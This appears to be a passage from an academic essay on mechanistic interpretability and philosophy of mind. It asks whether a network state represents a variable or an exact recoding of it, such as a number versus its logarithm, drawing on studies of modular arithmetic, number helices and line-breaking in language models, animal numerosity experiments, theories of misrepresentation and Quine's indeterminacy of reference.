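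In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, using the same set-up as Nanda's team. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on this task seem to use all frequencies, which suggested a different method from the one for addition. Nguyen found the same flat pattern when he analysed the numbers in their usual order, but only four frequencies stood out when he ordered them by their discrete logarithms. In that order, 496 of the 512 hidden neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

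*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that the task itself has a cyclic structure. The nonzero numbers modulo 113 form a single cycle of 112 under multiplication, so the Fourier analysis used for addition also applies to multiplication.

Nguyen concludes that the network reduces multiplication to addition of logarithms. This describes the layout well. However, the evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations, without interventions, and the mechanism appeared in only about 80% of the training runs on this modulus.

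The logarithm also isn't unique. Nguyen used powers of 3, but any of 48 numbers could serve as the base modulo 113. Changing the base multiplies every logarithm by a fixed number, just as switching from x to 5x multiplies every value by 5. This changes which four frequencies stand out but leaves the pattern just as sparse.

One of the four frequencies records only whether the logarithm is odd or even. The logarithm is even exactly when the number is a perfect square modulo 113. We could say that the network adds the parities of two logarithms, or that it works out whether a product is a square from whether its factors are. Both descriptions refer to the same activity in the same neurons, and neither is obviously more natural.

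### Number helices in language models

Numbers have an order and appear in many of a language model's tasks, which puts more constraints on how to describe the model's representation of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right.

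Earlier probing studies gave different descriptions of how models encode a number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a shape that combines a straight line with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. With only one circle, the shape would be a helix, like a coiled spring. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers encodes the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

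One experiment tested whether models use the fitted helix by running a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the state at that number with the fitted state for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for copying the actual state. Fitting only the helix's circles, without its line, gave 6.83, and a polynomial with the same number of terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

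"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add by the Clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. The paper identified these stages by replacing components' outputs with fitted helices, but couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the angles for a and b. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may also use other methods.

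Adding numbers by their positions on a straight line is simpler than using circles, as GPT-J does, but less accurate. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried it, under 20% of sums below 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself got over 80%. The best line fitted GPT-J's number states very well, with an R² of 0.997, but small errors in position are enough to move the result to a neighbouring number. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the model's use of circles to people's use of decimal digits instead of slide rules.

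GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it adds using circles. A system that added along a noisy line should usually miss by one or two. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. An error of 10 doesn't change a number's position on the circles for the last digit and for odd and even.

Examining the operation shows which part of the state matters for addition. A linear probe would have found the line but given little hint that the model depends mainly on the circles. The helix also rules out some recodings that remained possible in the small networks. On the circle that repeats every 10, addition can't distinguish x from 3x, but the line rules out 3x because it orders the numbers by size, and the last digits of 3x don't follow that order. Addition still can't distinguish x from ordinary multiples such as 2x, so only the tokens can settle that.

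It is less clear how the models multiply. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the right answer's score by 5.16 points, while nine directions found by principal component analysis raised it by 6.65, so the state probably has further structure that matters for this task. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test a logarithmic curve, so their results don't show whether the models also use something like a slide rule.

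### Counting characters to break a line

Modular and ordinary addition give exact recodings, while *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, deals with a conditional one. The study examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters so far in the line (c), the line width (w), and the number of characters remaining (r = w − c), then compare r with the length of the next word.

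The count and the remainder determine each other only when the line width is fixed. A count of 42 leaves 8 characters in a 50-character line and 38 in an 80-character line. The team wrapped the same prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues found the count in the early layers. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985, but the average states for the counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variance. They argue that a single dimension would either put neighbouring counts too close together or need a very large range of values. Extra dimensions also let later layers rotate the curve, which they couldn't do with a line.

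The model uses such rotations to compare the count with the width. Features at the line breaks record the width of the line just finished. Certain attention heads, which the paper calls boundary heads, rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together give a distinct result for each number.

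Their combined output is a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining and lies mostly in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The interventions support this account. Deleting the six count dimensions from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The team also tested a text with 50-character lines at character 42, where the next word needed ten characters. When they replaced the average state for 42 with the averages for other counts, the model's tendency to break the line changed to match the substituted count, and replacing only the six count dimensions was enough to produce this change. Deleting or replacing the two dimensions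 for characters remaining had similar effects.

These edits alone don't show that the early curve holds the count and the later one the remainder. In a text with 50-character lines, changing the count from 42 to 30 also changes the remainder from 8 to 20, just as flipping a disc in Othello changes both its colour and its owner. Varying the width distinguishes the two. The early curve still follows the count, and the boundary heads combine it with the width to produce the remainder. The network therefore represents both quantities, at different stages. The early separation is imperfect, since one of the count features responded more strongly near the end of the line.

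Gurnee and colleagues say their first attempts to understand the model through probes and interventions went badly. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They made progress after an automatic method broke the states into features and showed which features affected which. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same line-wrapping task to openly available models and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

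The study also provides evidence about whether the network represents the count or its logarithm, which is an exact recoding of the count. The paper describes boundary heads that respond at particular distances from the end of the line, as if they subtracted the count itself. A head that shifted a logarithmic scale by a fixed amount would instead respond at a fixed proportion of the line, perhaps 5 characters before the end of a 50-character line and 15 before the end of a 150-character one. The heads therefore favour the count, although its features cover wider ranges at higher counts, which looks like a compressed scale. This conclusion assumes that the operation is subtraction, and a more complicated operation on the logarithm could describe the same heads.

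### Linear or logarithmic scales in animals

Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening ranges to how animals perceive number. Psychologists have debated for decades whether animals represent number and time on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

Both sides start from Weber's law, the rule that the smallest difference we can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. For example, telling 10 from 15 is about as hard as telling 20 from 30. A logarithmic scale explains this if the noise is the same everywhere, because pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart on it. A linear scale also explains it if the noise grows in proportion to the quantity.

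Suppose an animal compares two quantities, the larger of which is k times the smaller, and the noise on each is normally distributed. The distance between them, divided by the noise in the comparison, is

- ln k / (σ√2) on a logarithmic scale with constant noise σ
- (k − 1) / (w√(1 + k²)) on a linear scale with noise w times the quantity

Both formulas depend only on the ratio k. If σ and w are both 0.2 and k is 1.5, the animal chooses correctly 92.4% of the time on the logarithmic scale and 91.7% on the linear one. A test of simple comparison would need a lot of data to detect such a small difference.

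In *Time Left*, Gibbon and Church (1981) looked for a task that required subtraction. Their rats and pigeons chose between two options. The standard option gave food S seconds after the choice took effect. The other gave food C seconds after the trial began, with C longer than S. If the choice took effect T seconds into the trial, the animal had to wait S seconds for the standard option and C − T seconds for the other.

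An animal that subtracts on a linear scale should switch to the running delay when C − T = S, which is at T = C − S. An animal that simply subtracts logarithms would compare log C − log T with log S and switch at T = C/S, measured in whatever unit the logarithm uses. Doubling both delays should therefore double the switch time if the scale is linear and leave it unchanged if the animal subtracts logarithms. The animals increasingly chose the running delay as the trial went on, and Gibbon and Church concluded that the pattern fitted a linear scale.

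Brannon and colleagues (2001) adapted the task to number in *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon*. Their pigeons compared a constant number with the number left after a subtraction. If the constant number is 4 and the starting number is 8, a bird that subtracts on a linear scale should switch after 4, and a bird that subtracts logarithms should switch after 2. If both numbers are doubled, the linear prediction rises to 8 and the logarithmic one stays at 2. The team concluded that the pigeons' scale for number was linear.

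Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of the logarithmic scale, argued in *Subtracting Pigeons* (2001) that the results did not rule it out. The logarithmic prediction assumes that the bird subtracts positions on its scale. A bird with a logarithmic scale could instead combine u and v into log(10ᵘ − 10ᵛ), the logarithm of the true remainder, and switch at the same point as a bird with a linear scale. It might also learn from many rewarded trials which option is better at each point, without subtracting anything. Cerutti and Staddon later tested the time task and argued in *Immediacy Versus Anticipated Delay in the Time-Left Experiment* (2004) that animals choose by how soon food follows each response, and that the results do not require them to subtract times.

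Neural recordings seemed to offer a way to study the code for number without inferring it from behaviour. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that saw a small number of dots and, after a delay, judged whether a second display had the same number. Many neurons responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it. On a linear scale, the responses fell off more slowly towards larger numbers than towards smaller ones. They were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale or one based on a power of the number, so Nieder and Miller concluded that the brain's code for number is compressed.

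The recordings are better evidence about the layout of the code than the pigeons' choices were, but they don't settle the dispute. A linear scale whose noise grows with the number can also produce responses that fall off more slowly towards larger numbers, although not with exactly the same shape. The recordings also don't show how other neurons use the code. If a later group of neurons treats each cell as a vote for its preferred number, averaging the votes gives the number on a linear scale, while averaging their logarithms gives it on a logarithmic scale.

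The pigeon experiments tested a scale together with an assumed operation, but the recordings measured a scale without identifying the operation. Recording from the neurons that combine two magnitudes while an animal subtracts would narrow down the possible pairs of scale and operation. If their activity followed the difference between the two incoming signals and also matched the true remainder, those signals would have to be laid out linearly. Dehaene's side could then no longer defend a logarithmic layout at that stage, although the signals could still be described logarithmically if a more complicated operation replaced subtraction.

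## Testing for misrepresentation

If examining the operations in the later layers doesn't settle which of two variables a state represents, the network's mistakes may help, because whether a state is mistaken depends on what it represents. Suppose a state matches the owner of an Othello disc on all but a few boards. On those boards, the state is wrong if it represents the owner, but it may be right if it represents another variable that usually matches the owner.

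### Why information alone leaves no room for error

Any rock expands slightly as it warms, so its size carries information about the temperature. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, contrasts an ordinary rock with a thermometer, which people make to show the temperature. A thermometer that reads 30°C on a 20°C day misrepresents the temperature, but a rock's size can't misrepresent it because the rock doesn't have the function of showing it. In the terminology Müller describes, information is always true and only a representation can be false.

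Many philosophers hold that a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. That belief is true on sunny days and false on all others, so a state that could not be false on a cloudy day would not be that belief.

Baker and colleagues use two examples to show why a definition of representation based on information can't account for misrepresentation. The first is a person wearing prism glasses that swap left and right. At least at first, the wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But the swap is a reversible recoding, so it doesn't change the mutual information between the wearer's visual states and the positions of objects.

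The other example is the common experience of seeing a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose the brain's fusiform face area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. (The experiment that Baker and colleagues cite did find differences.) If representing is only carrying information, this area accurately represents "face or outlet", and its response to an outlet is not an error. To call it an error, we need a further assumption, such as that the area's task is to identify other people. We could also assume that a linear reader uses the area's responses. If the responses to faces and outlets instead differ slightly, but this reader can't separate them completely, the cases it misclassifies are errors for that reader.

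Even when a system has clearly made a mistake, the state may not be the cause. Baker and colleagues point out that the prism wearer's visual system still contains usable information about where the object is, so one could say that the visual state is correct and the rest of the system misuses it.

### Correcting a state to see whether the output improves

Harding requires only that a state could in principle misrepresent a property. To test whether a particular state does, she proposes correcting it and checking whether the network then performs better.

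Her example is a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT represents parts of speech and has this one wrong. A state with no information about parts of speech would not misrepresent them, because it would not represent them at all.

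The test uses what Harding calls a modify intervention, which moves the state towards a chosen set of probabilities q for the labels. Every successful probe g that could plausibly stand in for the later layers must give predictions closer to q after the change a than before it:

KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

The intervention must also leave the probes' predictions about other properties nearly unchanged, as in her ablation test. She calls the intervention correct if q is the true set of probabilities. For "waltzes", q gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to "noun". If that probability rises from 10% to 80%, the divergence falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32.

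The state misrepresents the property if correcting the state improves the output in the expected way. Here, BERT should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. This test requires inputs on which the network fails, whereas an ablation is most informative on inputs that the network handles well.

One way to approximate a correct intervention is to repeatedly make the small change to the state that most reduces the probe's loss on the true label. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changing the predictions of probes for other properties.

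Copying in a state from another sentence is a poor substitute for correcting the original state. Suppose an investigator replaces BERT's state at "waltzes" with its state at a word that is plainly a noun. This corrects the state only if BERT represented the other word correctly, which the sentence doesn't guarantee. Harding notes that we want to know what would have happened if the state had been right, whereas the swap tests what happens when BERT is given its state from a different input.

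The test could also be useful for Othello-GPT, which predicts illegal moves more often after a player has passed. Perhaps in some of these failures the state represents the wrong player as next to move, with "mine" and "theirs" swapped. An investigator could correct the labels in those states and see whether the predicted moves became legal. If they did, that would be good evidence that the states had misrepresented who owned the discs.

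In this test, the researcher sets the standard of success by specifying the task and what makes one output better than another. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter requirement for the kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. A mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an outside observer's judgment. Othello-GPT partly meets this requirement, because training adjusted its weights to reduce errors in predicting moves. A task that a researcher invents after training played no such role in shaping the network.

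### The frog and the disjunction problem

Even if the correction works and the predicted moves become legal, we could still deny that the state was ever wrong. We could say it represents another variable, Y, which equals the disc's owner on boards where the state matches the owner and has the opposite value on all other boards. The state then matches Y on every board. We can define a variable like this for any network that makes mistakes, and the state will always fit it better than it fits the original variable.

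Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Most of these things around a pond are edible insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. When it does, its visual state is wrong if that state stands for "fly" or "food", and right if it stands for "small dark moving thing" or "fly or pellet".

The theory that a state represents whatever causes it fails because it rules out misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused the state that cats usually cause, the theory implies that the state meant "cat or small fox" all along and was therefore correct. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way.

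Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, gives two reasons why it is hard to say what a neuron represents. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and steer it towards prey. The first reason is that a chain of causes links the prey to the neurons, so their activity could represent a mosquito or the pattern of light that the mosquito casts on the retina. The second is that the mosquito has many properties at once, such as being black, small and nutritious. Artiga rejects the view that the neurons represent all of these together, because no scientist would attribute such a content to them.

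The disjunction problem resembles the problem of two variables that coincide on the data, with an animal's ancestral environment in place of the training set. If nearly every small dark moving thing in that environment was food, the frog's history gives little basis for deciding whether it represents food or small dark moving things.

### Five accounts of content

Most attempts to solve the problem appeal to functions. On the usual view, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A trait can therefore have a function that it fails to perform, as when damage stops a pineal gland from secreting melatonin. Teleological theories use this possibility of malfunction to explain how misrepresentation is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers also allow functions that arise through learning, which makes it easier to apply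 their theories to trained networks.

Fred Dretske says that a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. So a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold. To allow for misrepresentation, he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since it may fail to perform that function.

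Dretske then raised a problem for his proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A person with a bar magnet can draw them upwards, where they die. The magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske's solution was to require that the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant condition, so that what it represents could not be a fixed list of nearby signs. Philosophers dispute whether this works. If it does, it distinguishes two variables that coincide on the data, provided the system can learn to detect one without relying on the other.

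Ruth Millikan defines a state's content in terms of its consumer, the part of the system that responds to the state. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way on the past occasions that led to its selection. The function of a frog's tongue-darting mechanism is to feed the frog, and it did so when food was present, so the state that triggers it represents frog food. If the frog snaps at a pellet, the state has misrepresented the pellet as food.

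Her account separates two variables that coincide on the data if only one of them explains the consumer's success, but often more than one does. Artiga argues that mosquitoes sustained dragonflies because the mosquitoes were nutritious, small enough and not poisonous, and any of these properties could appear in a causal explanation.

The account can also favour a variable that seems wrong. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. Predators happen to hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. Pietroski wants to say that the state stands for red. Under Millikan's theory it does not, because responding to red did not in itself help the kimu survive.

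Karen Neander emphasises the producer, the part of the system that generates the state. On her view, a simple sensory state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this gives the frog's state a content like "This is a small dark moving thing", because the state carries information about how insects look. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore hasn't misperceived it, although snapping at it is bad for the frog. If two variables coincide on the data, Neander's account can separate them when the producer has the function of responding to only one of them.

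Jerry Fodor doubted that functions could solve the problem. He argued that if no pellets flew past the frog's ancestors, the history of selection fits "fly or pellet" as well as it fits "fly". Artiga, following Kim Sterelny, replies that one could equally well propose "mosquito or flying pig", and that ruling out such artificial properties is a general problem in philosophy. The variable Y, which copies Othello-GPT's mistakes, is artificial in much the same way.

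Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause Joan's state only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if Joan learned to recognise foxes, cats would still cause it. The state therefore stands for cats. For the frog, the test favours "small dark moving thing", because flies trigger the state only by looking like one. The test can separate variables that have always coincided, because it depends on what would happen under other conditions.

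In Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, as Harding summarises it, a state represents a property if it carries information about that property which helps to explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation between state and property must also hold for a single reason, which excludes coincidences. If the frog's task is to get food, information about food helps to explain its success, and snapping at a pellet is an error. This criterion distinguishes two variables that coincide on the data if information about only one of them helps to explain how the system performs its task.

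Millikan's and Shea's accounts both give a reason to say that Othello-GPT's state stands for the disc's owner and not for Y. The legal moves depend on who owns each disc, so the state's agreement with the owner explains why the network usually succeeds. The verdict is less clear for language models because, as Harding notes, they go through several stages of training with different objectives. BERT first learned to fill gaps in text and later to judge grammar, so a state might serve one task well and the other badly, and it is unclear which task sets the standard of correctness.

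### Why exact recodings stay tied

None of this helps much in distinguishing a number N from its logarithm, because a state is wrong about a variable and any exact recoding of it on exactly the same inputs. If a state stands for 1,000 when the true number is 100, it also stands for a logarithm of 3 when the true logarithm is 2. Correcting one corrects the other, so any improvement in the output is the same.

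The five accounts would need something else to distinguish N from log N:

| Account | What would favour N over log N |
|---|---|
| Dretske | The state has the function of indicating N but not log N |
| Millikan | The consumer's past success depended on a match with N but not with log N |
| Neander | The state has the function of responding to N but not to log N |
| Fodor | The state would still respond to N if it stopped responding to log N |
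| Shea | Information about N explains the task better than information about log N |

It is hard to see how a system could meet Dretske's, Millikan's, Neander's or Fodor's condition unless properties that coincide by necessity can still differ in their effects. In the honeybee's waggle dance, one of Millikan's favourite examples, other bees use the length and direction of the dancer's run to work out how far and in which direction to fly. We could match the length of the run to the distance of the nectar or to the logarithm of that distance, and the bees would find nectar on the same flights either way.

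Shea's condition is easier to meet, because an explanation that mentions N might be simpler than one that mentions log N. But which explanation is simpler depends on the operations we attribute to the later layers, and we can redescribe those operations along with the variable, as in the slide rule example.

Restricting the decoder creates an apparent exception, but it only restates the earlier result about usable information. If a state stores log₂ x and we count a linear decoder's errors as misrepresentations, the state misrepresents x but not log₂ x.

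Errors can, however, distinguish a variable from a conditional recoding of it. If Othello-GPT's state is wrong about a disc's owner but right about the turn, it implies the wrong colour. If it is wrong about both, the errors cancel and it implies the right colour. A network that failed to register a pass might therefore get every disc's owner wrong but every disc's colour right.

### How far off an estimate is

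So far, we have treated an estimate as either right or wrong. When the variable is a quantity, we can also measure how wrong the estimate is, and the answer depends on the scale. Suppose a network has to estimate a number x that is equally likely to be 4 or 16. If training penalises the squared error on x, the best estimate is the mean, 10. If it penalises the squared error on log₂ x, which is either 2 or 4, the best estimate of log₂ x is 3, so the best estimate of x is 2³ = 8.

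| Estimate | Average squared error on x | Average squared error on log₂ x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 40 | 1.00 |

For any recoding f, the estimate of x that minimises the average squared error on f(x) is f⁻¹(E[f(x)]), where E is the average over the possible values. Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same estimate, because converting an average temperature gives the average of the converted temperatures. The estimates from a number and its logarithm differ noticeably only when the network's uncertainty covers a wide range. If the number is equally likely to be 99 or 101, the estimates are 100 using the number and 99.995 using its logarithm.

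The difference also depends on using squared error. The estimate that minimises the average absolute error is the median, which any increasing recoding preserves. If 4, 16 and 64 are equally likely, minimising squared error gives an estimate of 28 when the error is measured on x and 16 when it is measured on log₂ x, while minimising absolute error gives 16 in both cases. A language model that assigns a probability to each possible answer doesn't have to produce a single estimate. If only 4 and 16 are possible and they are equally likely, it can give each 50%.

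The result of a correction test can depend on the scale used to measure error. Suppose the true value of x is 4, and an imperfect correction changes the network's estimate from 1 to 9. The squared error rises from 9 to 25 when measured on x but falls from 4 to about 1.37 when measured on log₂ x. A complete correction, which changes the estimate to 4, reduces the error to zero on both scales.

An estimate of 8 instead of 10 is therefore a real difference in behaviour, but it may reveal only the training objective. A network trained on the squared error of x should learn to answer 10 even if one of its layers stores logarithms, provided that the later layers can still tell which values are possible. Researchers may also choose the scale for convenience, as Zhu and colleagues did when they trained their number probes on logarithms. We can also redescribe the objective itself. If u = log₂ x and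 û is the estimate of u, the squared error on x is

(2ᵘ − 2^û)²

This is an error measure for u, and it also makes 10 the best estimate of x. We can therefore use the choice between 8 and 10 as evidence for a variable only if we have already decided that squared error is the right measure for that variable. Similarly, addition favoured a variable only once we had fixed the operation.

Someone who accepts a function-based theory could answer that the training objective doesn't compete with content as an explanation, because it helps determine what the network's states are for. If training penalised errors by their ratio, perhaps the states have the function of tracking ratios. This is reasonable, but the objective applies to the output, and extending it to a state several layers earlier requires a further argument. Someone can also care about ratios without representing logarithms, as when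 a shopkeeper minds a 10% error equally on every bill but still thinks about amounts of money.

An experiment could at least show where in the network the compromise occurs. It would record the network's state when the input specifies 8, when it specifies 10, and when it specifies only that the number is 4 or 16. If the state for the uncertain input is the same as the state for 8, the earlier layers must already have reduced the two possibilities to 8, since the later layers receive the same state in both cases. If the uncertain state differs from the states for both 8 and 10, it may preserve the two possibilities. Baker and colleagues mention theories on which it is best for a system to represent whole probability distributions in this way. If it does, retraining only the later layers with a different objective might change the answer from 8 to 10 without changing the state.

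Finding that the earlier layers had arrived at 8 would help show how the network combines possibilities, but not whether the state stands for a number or its logarithm. The earlier layers could have averaged two logarithms or taken the geometric mean of two numbers, which are the same calculation.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman leaves the possibility of misrepresentation out of his conditions for identifying representations because he thinks neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own. An accurate map can lead to failure if the driver uses it badly, and an inaccurate one can lead to success. For example, a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would. In a footnote, he also raises the worry that knowledge is a representational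 state, yet nobody can know something false.

Harding keeps the criterion because researchers want to explain why models fail, presumably so they can correct them. Her test also avoids part of Yetman's objection because it changes the state but not the later layers, so the procedure stays the same. She says only that an incorrect representation typically makes performance worse, which allows for the driver who stays on the highways.

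Harding could add that the map contains no errors relevant to highway driving. Yetman anticipates this reply and objects to making representation relative to a task, since having a map should explain a person's ability to get from any point in the city to any other. This is a fair criticism of Harding's wording, but the criterion could require the possibility of error without mentioning a task. Yetman's own example depends on that possibility, because the highway map is a bad map only if it misrepresents the other streets. They disagree mostly about whether to use error as a test for representation, and much less about whether representations can be wrong.

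Knowledge is a weaker counterexample than it seems to the claim that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The brain state that underlies someone's knowledge that it is sunny could presumably have occurred on a cloudy day, when it would have been a false belief.

The misrepresentation criterion is clearly useful for excluding Y, the variable that copies Othello-GPT's mistakes. Yetman's other conditions don't obviously exclude it, because the state carries information about Y, and Y agrees with the disc's owner almost everywhere, so behaviour related to one is nearly always related to the other. If we define Y as whatever the state indicates, the state can never misrepresent it, and the criterion rules it out. If we define Y as a fixed list of values for each board, a hardware fault could in principle make the state differ from the list, so the criterion alone doesn't exclude Y. Harding's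 test would still find no input on which the normally running network misrepresents Y, because the state would already match Y and there would be nothing to correct. The criterion gives no similar reason to reject the logarithm of a number, since a state can misrepresent the logarithm whenever it can misrepresent the number.

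## Whether any fact remains when every test is tied

Suppose a state contains a number s that goes up by 1 each time a positive number x doubles, so that s is 2 when x is 4 and 3 when x is 8. An investigator has confirmed this layout and shown that the later layers use s. x and log₂ x are still tied as accounts of what the state represents. Any intervention that changes one changes the other, the later operations can be described correctly in terms of either, and the state misrepresents both on the same inputs. When s is 2, does the state represent x being 4 or log₂ x being 2?

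If every test is tied between a variable and its recoding, some philosophers would say there is no further fact about which one the network represents. Others think the network really represents one of the two, even if no test on it could reveal which. Still others think the answer depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

### Reinterpreting every word at once

The argument that nothing is left to find out comes from W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker calls out "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, "undetached rabbit part" fits every such occasion just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The translator can't settle the matter by pointing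 to an ear and then a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". If both translations are changed together, they still fit all the speaker's answers, just as a network's variable and operations can be redescribed together and still fit every test result.

Quine's favourite version of the argument uses proxy functions. He defines a proxy function as any explicit one-to-one transformation of the objects we talk about (quoted in Reynolds 1994, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*). When we apply a proxy function f, a name that referred to a now refers to f(a), and a predicate is now true of f(a) exactly when it was true of a. Every sentence keeps its wording and truth value.

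The base-two logarithm can serve as a proxy function for positive numbers. The numeral "4" then refers to 2, and "is even" is true of the logarithms of even numbers. "4 is even" remains true, because 2 is the logarithm of an even number. In "4 + 8 = 12", the numerals refer to 2, 3 and about 3.58, and "+" stands for the operation that takes u and v to log₂(2ᵘ + 2ᵛ). That sentence also remains true, and nothing in our use of arithmetic would reveal the reinterpretation.

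Hilary Putnam used a similar reshuffling of words and objects to argue against the view that the world has exactly one true and complete description, independent of us. His reshuffling preserves each sentence's truth value in every possible situation, not just the actual one. He concluded that the world does not attach our words to particular objects, and that if we don't interpret our languages, nothing does.

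*The Price of Inscrutability* separates two premises in arguments of this kind. The first is that many assignments of reference to individual words give the right results for whole sentences, a technical claim that logicians can prove or disprove. The second is that the only constraints on what words refer to are constraints on whole sentences. The paper calls this thesis distinctive and controversial, although Quine, Davidson, Putnam and Lewis all accepted some form of it. For networks, the counterpart of the first premise is the theorem that any invertible recoding of a causal model's variables yields an equivalent model. The counterpart of the second would be that only a state's causes and effects constrain its content.

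### An unknown fact or no fact

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that any body of evidence fits more than one theory, in physics as well as in translation. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about whether trees exist, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently.

Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between a question the evidence doesn't settle and one that has no right answer. Even if we choose one of the theories of nature that the evidence allows, and it settles every physical question, both translations of "Gavagai" still fit the physical facts. Quine also held that there are no facts about a subject beyond those the physical facts determine. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

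This reasoning is easier to apply to a network than to a speaker. A researcher can have every weight, every activation and the training data, and both x and log₂ x still fit them all. Someone who believes there is a further fact about which one the network represents must either say which of these known facts determines it or look outside the network and its training.

Quine's critics mostly look for something he left out. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that Quine's argument needs the assumption that only the use of language, described in terms of behaviour, determines reference. Causation is an obvious candidate for what is missing. London causes people to talk about London and Mount Everest doesn't, which seems a good reason to reject a proxy function that takes London to Everest. But causation doesn't help us decide whether s represents x or log₂ x.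 If four dots in an image cause s to be 2, the same dots make x equal to 4 and log₂ x equal to 2. An exact recoding is therefore a harder case than many of Quine's own examples for those who believe there is a further fact.

Reynolds raises a different objection. If f takes London to Everest, "London is foggy" translates as "f(London) is the proxy of a foggy place". Given convincing evidence that Everest had never existed, we would still accept the original sentence but not the translation, so the same evidence doesn't support both. We can repair this by letting f take London to Everest if Everest exists and to London otherwise. But we can still infer from the translation that something is f(London), which doesn't follow from the original.

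The sentences "x is 4" and "log₂ x is 2" also differ in these ways. A child who has never heard of logarithms will accept the first and not the second. However, Reynolds compares two sentences, each with its own evidence and consequences, while the network in our example has a single state with one set of causes and effects. The two sentences are in the investigator's language, and nothing in the network has to correspond to the difference between them.

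Reynolds argues that Quine fails to persuade anyone who starts from the ordinary view that reference is determinate, though he doesn't claim to have proved that view. For the same reason, he rejects Putnam's habit of answering an objection by applying a proxy function to its words. Someone who doesn't yet accept such reinterpretations has no reason to accept this one.

### Davidson's temperature scales

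Donald Davidson, Quine's student, agreed that many schemes of reference work equally well but found this harmless. He imagined a scheme on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both this scheme and the usual one. An interpreter can use either scheme but can't switch halfway through a sentence.

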